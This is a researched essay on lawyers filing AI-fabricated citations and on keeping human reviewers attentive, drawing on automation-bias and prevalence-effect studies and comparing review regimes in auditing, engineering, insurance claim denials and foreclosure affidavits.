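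The second row describes someone like Cooper or Cranford, who signs a colleague's work and sees no sign of AI. On these numbers, no plausible fine would make a full lookup worthwhile, since the break-even penalty of $200,000 is nearly twice the total in *Couvrette*. A plausible fine could justify a cheaper check. If the signer spends five minutes asking who opened the cases, and asking reliably leads someone to open them, the signer's cost is $25 and the break-even penalty falls to $25,000.

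A suspension costs a lawyer much more than most fines. A lawyer who earns $150,000 a year would lose $75,000 in a six-month suspension. That would exceed the break-even penalty in the third row only if suspensions were as frequent as assumed in the table, but most filers never face one.

In this calculation, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. If courts ran every citation through a lookup tool and penalized 98% of the lawyers who filed fabricated cases, the break-even fine in the first row would drop from $5,000 to about $510, close to the lowest amount in Robinson's survey. The fine in the second row would drop from $200,000 to about $20,400.

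Better detection also corrects the brief in front of the judge, which a larger fine doesn't, and it doesn't depend on the lawyer's ability to pay. Wilson agreed to pay her $7,500 fine at $250 a month but had made no payments by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. Rule 11 also limits a penalty to what deterrence requires, so judges can't simply multiply fines to make up for uncaught errors.

Someone at the court would also have to investigate each alert, because databases lack some real decisions. A lookup tool does little about the errors in the third row, where the cited cases exist. To catch those, courts will still depend largely on opponents who read the cases.

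The calculation leaves out the wish to win, professional pride and the fear of losing clients, all of which give lawyers more reason to check. It also assumes that lawyers weigh the pros and cons before filing, but Seth said he had meant to check and forgot. A penalty can influence someone like him only if it leads him or his firm to set up, in advance, a routine that doesn't rely on memory.

### Penalties that change the next brief

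Some judges now order changes in how lawyers work. Robinson made Seth and Joe file new checking procedures. In *Haddock*, a family case in Tulsa, Oklahoma, the judge imposed a payment of $22,749 and a bar referral, and also ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base, its store of reusable legal material. An audit makes sense if a false citation could have ended up in a template. The Texas bankruptcy lawyer blamed his errors on an old template he hadn't verified, so an audit would have suited his case better than the six hours of AI training the judge ordered.

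In *Lnu*, the judges required every lawyer at Sethi's firm to attach a sworn statement to every filing for two years. The signer must state whether anyone used generative AI, name the tool, and certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. A Missouri judge has also ordered a self-represented litigant to provide a certificate with every future filing.

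In the *Lnu* statement, the judges warned that misrepresented authorities may prove more dangerous in the long run than fabricated ones, and insisted that lawyers read what they cite. But their certificate covers only whether the authority exists, so a lawyer at the firm could truthfully swear to it after a quick lookup, without reading the authority.

Ordering lawyers to tell other people about their misconduct may do more. Manasco made the three Butler Snow lawyers send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and the Ninth Circuit did the same to Sethi and Rounds. This embarrasses the lawyers and raises the chance of catching another error, because every opponent who receives the order has a reason to check their next brief.

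There is little evidence on whether any of this prevents repeat offending. Some people continue after a warning. Feldman kept filing fake citations while the judge was asking for corrections, and Charlotin's list records a "Warning (again)" for one self-represented litigant in New Mexico. Sethi had cited the same invented case, *Eduardo v. Garland*, in another appeal, but the Ninth Circuit found that brief before it punished him, so the brief isn't evidence of whether the punishment worked.

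These examples can't show how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend, because a lawyer who reforms doesn't appear in a new decision. Researchers could check a sample of later briefs by lawyers named in sanctions orders, comparing those who were fined with those who had to change their procedures. Judges probably reserve the stricter orders for the worst offenders, so a fair comparison would have to match lawyers whose original misconduct was similar.

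## Keeping reviewers attentive

Even when a firm names a checker and says exactly what to compare, the checker's attention can drift, as Lunsford's did when he skimmed the second Butler Snow motion. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, researchers give participants a machine that is usually right and count how often the participants notice when it is wrong.

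### Wrong answers and missing ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two errors this bias can cause. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

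A lawyer makes a commission error by filing a fabricated case supplied by an AI tool, and an omission error by failing to notice that the tool left out a binding decision against the client. Opening every source cited in the brief won't reveal the missing decision.

Skitka measured both errors in 80 students, who performed simplified flight tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

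Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one of these students followed none.

Students who used the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So a warning that AI makes mistakes, like the one Butler Snow's general counsel sent in 2023, may lower people's opinion of a tool without making them check it.

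In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### What the reviewer answers for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability helps. The participants were again students doing simulated flight tasks with an imperfect aid. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Other groups had to justify a narrower part of the job, such as speed or tracking the target, and one group did not have to justify anything.

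Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors, but students held accountable for something else did not benefit in the same way. Law firms could have the same problem if an associate's boss notices only late drafts and unbilled hours, because neither gives the associate a reason to read the cases a draft cites.

A smaller experiment supports this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except when they were held accountable.

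Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, whichever group they were in.

Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and can lose their licences, so an experimenter's request to explain themselves may have made little difference. Lawyers are in a similar position, so another formal duty may not change their behaviour much either. The link between feeling more accountable and checking more is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for it afterwards and because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

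### When accountability makes people think

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on whether having to explain a judgment improves it. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

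People can save effort by agreeing with their audience if they know what it thinks. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the useful kind is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

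Court sanctions usually come too late to meet these conditions. By the time a judge asks about a citation, the lawyer has signed the brief and has a strong reason to defend it. Forey's reference to "cosmetic errors" and Sethi's to "typographical errors" closely resemble defensive bolstering, although both also had an obvious motive to mislead.

A junior lawyer's first audience is also usually a partner whose wishes are clear. Cranford could assume that Reeves wanted the motions filed with his new citations in them. A reviewer from outside the team would be a better audience, particularly if the junior knew before starting that the reviewer would pick some citations and ask what the cases say.

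Lerner and Tetlock's conditions come mainly from experiments on forming opinions and weighing evidence. A citation check depends more on opening the source than on balanced thinking, so it may not need every condition. If a partner always asks "Which page did you read?", the reviewer can predict the question, but the easiest way to satisfy the partner is still to read the page.

### Process or outcome

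Process accountability means being answerable for how one reached a decision, as when a partner asks an associate to show which pages they read. Outcome accountability means being answerable for how the decision turned out. A partner relies on it when they say only that there had better not be any fake cases.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability works better than outcome accountability in most laboratory studies. People who must explain their methods search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less inclined to keep investing in something that is failing. One explanation is that outcome accountability raises people's stress without giving them guidance on what to do differently.

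The advantage does not always appear. Across three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgments when people could add up the clues, but not when the right answer depended on how the clues combined. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no improvement in either kind of task, and having to justify a judgment only made people less confident in it.

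Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organizations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so they had to think about what they could defend. An organization usually tells its staff which procedure to follow, and they can follow it without thinking, which would turn process accountability into paperwork. The experiments may also have treated the process groups more respectfully, by interviewing them about their reasoning while others only received a bonus for correct answers.

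A fixed procedure is less of a worry for checking citations, as long as nobody can complete it without finding the error. An associate who opens each case and copies out the supporting sentence will catch most fabrications, even when working mechanically. A checklist will help less in deciding whether a brief has missed an important argument, because that takes more judgment.

In practice, a signature rule mostly creates outcome accountability. Under Rule 11 the signer certifies a reasonable inquiry, which is a matter of process, but a judge rarely asks about that inquiry until someone has found an error. Castel questioned LoDuca about his review only after the cases turned out to be missing. A lawyer who checks nothing usually doesn't have to explain that if the filing happens to be correct. Texas's proposed promise to verify would work the same way unless judges also questioned lawyers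 about filings with no known errors.

A managing partner can pick a filing at random each month and ask the lawyer how they checked its citations. This makes lawyers accountable for their checking process, because they have to explain it even if every citation was correct.

### Why rare errors get through

Better AI tools also make reviewing harder, because reviewers seldom find errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

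Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects on a cluttered background, a task a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

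Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms into the normal workload of hospital radiologists for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when half the cases they read had cancer. This happened even though their licences and their patients' health depended on the ordinary work.

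The table applies Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's miss rates to 1,000 AI-written citations. It assumes that a reviewer spends six minutes on each citation, or 100 hours in total, whichever tool produced them.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 100 | 10 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 16% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 84 | 7 |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 3 |
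| Reviewer's time per error caught | 1.2 hours | 14.3 hours |

The better tool still reduces the number of errors that get through, from 16 to three. But that is only about a fivefold improvement, although the tool itself improved tenfold. If the reviewer had stayed as alert as before, 1.6 errors would have got through.

The better tool with no reviewer would leave ten errors, fewer than the worse tool leaves after 100 hours of review. A firm could therefore cut its errors by upgrading the tool and dropping the review. That may be acceptable for internal notes, but if each brief has 40 citations, ten false citations in 1,000 still means one for every two or three briefs. Firms will be tempted to drop the review anyway, because a reviewer checking the better tool's output works for nearly two days between one error and the next (last row). People who approve the actions of AI agents face the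 same problem when almost every request is harmless.

Very rare errors may be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers caught citation errors at the same rates, and one kind of error became ten times rarer, falling from 1.4% to 0.14% of citations, the number they missed would barely change, from about 11 to 10 per 10,000 citations.

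These numbers come from people glancing at pictures. But a lawyer who looks up a fabricated case gets no result, which is hard to overlook. The prevalence effect probably matters more when reviewers read the cited page, because a tired reviewer can see the right topic and move on. It could also discourage reviewers from checking at all if a colleague's citations have always been right.

### Doctors reviewing AI output

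Recent experiments in medicine put licensed professionals in a position much like a supervising lawyer's. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. One group was offered sound advice, while for the other the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases.

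The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Flawed advice can therefore mislead doctors even after a substantial course. The course may still have helped, because the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that training reduced commission errors, since that training did not eliminate them either.

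Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment that used a simulated AI system instead of a language model. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
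|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The system was wrong 30% of the time after the first ten cases, so the rarity of errors cannot be the only reason people accept bad output. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

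*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger benefit from experience. In its randomized simulation, doctors at two levels of training assessed written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. The more advanced doctors had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample included only about 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), so the true benefit could be much smaller.

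Explaining AI output to reviewers is not a dependable remedy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without help. It adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. This fits Verma's finding that models often invent a reason when they approve a bad citation.

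Results from real clinics look more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot called PreA helped some specialists before they saw their patients. If these doctors had simply adopted its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. A classifier could not tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

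This conflicts with the simulations less than it appears to. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial cannot show whether doctors would have caught it. The specialists also met their patients and could form their own view. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write medical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may similarly be because errors were common in those notes and a clinician who took part in the conversation knows what the note should say. Even so, the paper warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

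Reviewers seem to do best when they know something about the right answer that did not come from the AI. A lawyer who reviews a brief without opening the cases it cites does not have that knowledge.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to give reviewers that knowledge is to have them form a view before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants who had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so people in an office might work around them.

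Professionals who decide before seeing an AI's advice can end up rejecting good advice along with bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. People may defend their first answer, much as Lerner and Tetlock would predict.

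A reviewer checking a brief could open each cited page and write one sentence about what the court decided before reading how the brief describes it. This should work well for catching misrepresented authorities, because the reviewer isn't looking for words that match the brief. It would add perhaps a minute per citation, so a firm might reserve it for the cases an argument depends on. To catch omissions, another lawyer could list the decisions they expect to see and only then open the draft. No trial has shown how much either method would help lawyers.

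### Shorter sessions and fresh reviewers

Attention on dull monitoring tasks declines with time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance fell within half an hour. This suggests limiting how many citations one person checks in a sitting.

The effect may be weaker for experts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial on the mammograms of almost 1.2 million women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram. In half the batches, the second reader went through the images in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not be tired for the same women. This did not increase the number of cancers they found. The trial suggests that a firm shouldn't expect much from small changes to the schedule. It doesn't show that a lawyer can check 200 citations overnight without getting worse at it, because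 the batches were fairly small and the readers could take breaks.

A volume limit is easier to justify by arithmetic. At ten minutes per citation, a reviewer with two hours can check 12. If a partner hands over 40, even an alert reviewer will have to hurry or skip some.

Firms can also rotate who reviews whose work. There is little direct evidence that this helps, and errors will be just as rare for a new reviewer as they were for the last one. The main benefit may be social, since a reviewer from another team would be less inclined than Cranford or LoDuca to trust a colleague's work without checking it. That reviewer would also know less about the case, so rotation is better suited to checking citations than to checking facts.

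### Feedback and planted errors

Most reviewers never learn what they missed, because nobody checks after them. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of improving the search for rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of trials with many targets and telling them how they had done. They then found more of the rare targets, but also raised more false alarms.

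Lawyers can be much more suspicious than radiologists because a false alarm in a law office usually means rereading a page, while one in a hospital can lead to a biopsy.

A simpler remedy for some misses is to give reviewers a chance to correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often saw the target but had already answered too fast, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct the last response. A firm could have the checker finish an hour before the filing deadline, which would leave time to return to anything that seemed odd but would not help if the checker had never opened the case.

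Planted errors give reviewers practice and feedback. Airport security agencies already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they noticed. A law firm could do the same by adding a false citation to a draft before review and revealing it when the reviewer finishes. If a draft has 40 citations and AI gets 1% of them wrong, one planted error raises the share of bad citations from 1% to about 3.4%. Judging by the laboratory figures, that should help a little, but 3.4% is still far below the rate at which people search best.

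The firm would also learn how well its reviewers catch errors, without waiting for a judge to find the ones they missed. A precise measurement would take time, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all nonexistent cases, reviewers can catch every one by checking that each cited case exists, without reading any of them. Liu et al. and Verma have already built sets of altered citations for testing software, and firms could use similar sets to test reviewers.

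A planted case could reach a court, so someone other than the reviewer would have to keep a list of the planted citations, remove them all after the review and check the final version against the list before filing. Planting errors only in practice copies of old briefs is safer, but reviewers would know they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual.

How managers respond to a miss could matter as much as the test itself. Patil and colleagues note that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent, and that small changes in wording can make a friendly question sound like an accusation. If a missed error costs an associate part of a bonus, the associate may try to guess which citations are planted. If the partner opens the case with the associate and asks what made the citation look right, they may find a cause the firm can fix, such as having only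 two hours to check 40 citations.

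## How auditors, engineers and doctors are made to review

Auditors, engineers and the doctors who decide insurance claims also sign off on work done by other people or machines. Like the bar, each field makes a named person responsible for the work, but the fields differ in what that person must write down and who reviews it afterwards.

### A file that a stranger can follow

An outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a public company's accounts are fairly stated. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to set rules for these audits and inspect the firms that do them.

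One engagement partner leads each audit. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, partners may ask colleagues to help supervise, but this "does not replace or reduce" their own responsibility. A lawyer who signs a brief has a similar duty, but the auditing standard also specifies what supervising involves. Supervisors must tell each team member what a procedure is for, how much of it to do and what problems to expect. Before the firm releases its report, they must review whether the work was done and supports the conclusions. The partner must personally review the papers on significant findings. Riskier work and work by less skilled staff need closer supervision. Under such a rule, a supervisor would have had to tell Doell, the associate in the *Lexos* case, whether his job included checking citations.

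The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, has less in common with the bar's rules. The audit file must "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed", and show who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. For example, an auditor who tests sales invoices might record starting at number 452 and taking every 40th one, so that another auditor can pull the same invoices and repeat the test. The PCAOB expects supporting papers behind each completed step, not just initials on a checklist.

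The team must also keep evidence that contradicts its conclusions. It has 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the final file, which the firm keeps for seven years. After those 14 days, nobody may delete anything, and every addition must include a name, a date and a reason. If the file does not show that a step took place, the auditor's word alone is not enough to prove that it did. With a file like this, Seth could have seen that he had not yet checked his citations in *Lexos*.

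A second partner then reviews the audit. PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires this reviewer to be competent enough to have led the audit, and generally bars anyone who led either of the previous two audits. The reviewer may not make decisions for the team, and the firm cannot release its report until the reviewer approves. The file must identify the documents the reviewer read. Reviewers concentrate on the team's main judgments and do not repeat the audit, so they could still miss a fabricated invoice.

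### What the inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and examined parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors choose many of the audits by risk and some at random, and firms cannot influence the selection. Inspectors report a "Part I.A" deficiency when they believe a firm issued its audit opinion without enough appropriate evidence.

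Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) reports that the share of audits with such a deficiency across all inspected firms rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the newest figures for the six largest firms.

| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
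|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% | – |

These rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are, because inspectors look for risky audits. But firms still issued many opinions without enough evidence, even though they had detailed rules and knew inspectors might come. Audits of brokerage firms were worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

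A company's accounts can be right even when the audit of them is deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement (a correction of published accounts). The number of audits inspected at the six largest firms was also 312, and by Ho and Flook's figures about 39 of those were deficient. The industry offers the low restatement rate as reassurance, but it also shows that inspectors, unlike judges, often find skipped work that did no visible harm.

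The figures are weaker evidence on how often firms need to be inspected, because a firm's size and resources may affect its deficiency rate more than the inspection schedule does. Small independent firms, inspected every three years, had three times the Big Four's deficiency rate in 2024. But foreign members of the global networks, which the PCAOB also generally inspects every three years, had a rate of 26%, the same as the six largest US firms combined. Eight independent firms that the PCAOB inspected every year had a rate of 52%.

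### Better audits or softer inspectors?

EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. He also calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, instead of 8%, if earlier trends had continued.

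Kramer suspects that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has become more lenient, but admits that this explanation is speculative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board removed any.

Other evidence is mixed. The PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The new chair plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). But BDO's rate fell by 26 percentage points in 2024, before any of these changes, and by another 26 in 2025, so some of the improvement is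 probably real.

A deficiency rate therefore depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. It is still more than the legal profession has.

Auditors can also fake the records. In 2016 the PCAOB warned firms about people improperly altering files in connection with inspections, and the Center for Audit Quality passed the warning on to auditors in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016). Three years later KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors would examine and revised the files.

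The SEC found in May 2024 that staff at BF Borgers, a small firm with hundreds of clients, had copied papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The files recorded planning meetings that never happened and falsely showed that a second reviewer had approved the work. The PCAOB inspected the firm in 2023, so inspection did not prevent the fraud. But unlike LoDuca, who only had to sign, BF Borgers had to fabricate records for each audit, and investigators could later use them as evidence.

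### Engineers and responsible charge

State laws generally let engineers seal a drawing only if they prepared it or had "responsible charge" of the work. The model law published by the national council of state licensing boards defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". The engineer is supposed to take part as the design develops, whereas a lawyer can satisfy Rule 11 by properly checking a finished brief.

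Florida's licensing board requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions in a project, such as why they chose a material or a method of analysis. Their answers must be detailed enough to show that they made those decisions and knew enough to make them, which would be hard for someone who only glanced at the drawings.

In Florida, engineers who want to put their own seal on plans that another engineer has already sealed need not redraw them, but they must be able to produce evidence, such as calculations and site visits, that they have "rethought and reworked the entire design process". This requires much more than reading the plans and finding nothing wrong.

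In 1986 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a harder case. The chief engineer of a large firm helped set the concept for each project and answered technical questions, but was too busy to check the designs in detail. He sealed them anyway because he trusted the people he had hired. The board concluded that this was unethical. More recently it criticized an engineer who had given AI-generated plans only a high-level review, which failed to catch wrong dimensions and missing safety features. Neither opinion is binding, but in both the board rejected the excuse that LoDuca, Cooper and Cranford all relied on.

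Licensing boards call sealing unreviewed work "plan stamping" and punish it with anything from a reprimand or fine to the loss of a licence. The best-known case about what a seal obliges an engineer to do followed the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator's drawings used two sets of shorter rods and hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

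A technician at the engineering firm asked about the change, and the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, replied that it was essentially the same as the original. The firm stamped the drawings as reviewed and returned them, though nobody had calculated whether the connections would hold. Missouri's board revoked the licences of both Duncan and Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans and left the work to Duncan. A state appeals court upheld both decisions in 1988 and rejected the argument that Gillum could delegate his responsibility.

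Building departments look at many plans before they issue a permit, but licensing boards mostly act on complaints. No American body inspects a national sample of sealed plans to see whether the engineers did the work, so nobody can say whether responsible charge produces more checking than the bar's rules do, even though the duty is stricter as written.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers can refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary, and many plans promise that a doctor will make that judgment. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on each claim with the procedures the company accepted for it, and the doctors signed off on denying claims that didn't match. According to NFP's summary of the report in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI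 Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time. Anyone who knew the number of denials and doctors could have worked out that nobody was reading the files. Cigna had the numbers, and ProPublica got them from internal records. Patients had no access to them, and according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

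Cigna replied publicly that PxDx was a simple tool for paying claims faster, that it covered common and fairly cheap procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" or that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The company has a point that a doctor need not think afresh about every routine test. A doctor could decide once that a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis and apply that rule many times. But a doctor who never opens a patient's file cannot know whether it contains a second diagnosis or a family history that makes the test necessary.

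Federal judge Dale Drozd ruled on part of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as the plans required. Drozd answered that a plan promising a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

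Drozd had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. He also dismissed much of the case. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed the system had not handled their denials. None of the six had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The case is still far from a verdict. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, which leaves two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides asked in the same filing for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue over whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

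California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. That rule doesn't specify what the professional has to read, so Cigna could argue that it complied. A newer California law, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from making these denials and requires the professional to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time, and insurers have a financial reason to keep reviews short, because short reviews save the doctor's time and may also save the cost of the claim. Drozd reasoned that requiring a professional's review makes insurers likely to pay more claims.

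### Ten thousand signatures a month

The mortgage affidavits of 2010 show how a company can satisfy a strict legal requirement on paper. In many American states, a lender must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, the lender usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts.

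In June 2010, a volunteer lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, under oath. Stephan testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left about a minute for each even if he did nothing else all day. He said that he checked little beyond the borrower's name and the figures, did not look at whether the exhibits were attached, and did not sign in front of the notary, who was supposed to witness the signature. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon stopped foreclosures. In 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required people who sign foreclosure affidavits to review the borrower's records first.

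The law had required personal knowledge all along. The companies could have given employees time to acquire it, but it was cheaper to employ people just to sign. The notary was meant to be a safeguard, but ended up signing without checking anything. Most homeowners had no lawyer to question the signer or the notary. Federal examiners later reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, so many of the unread affidavits were probably right about the main point. This may help explain why the practice lasted so long.

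### The five regimes side by side

| Field | Who answers | Record of the review | Who inspects it, and how often | What rubber-stamping looked like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Every signer | Usually none | Opponents and judges, if they look up the sources | LoDuca read for "flow" |
| Company audits | Engagement partner | A file showing who did and reviewed each step, and when | A second partner on every audit; the PCAOB on selected audits, every one to three years | BF Borgers changed the dates on old papers |
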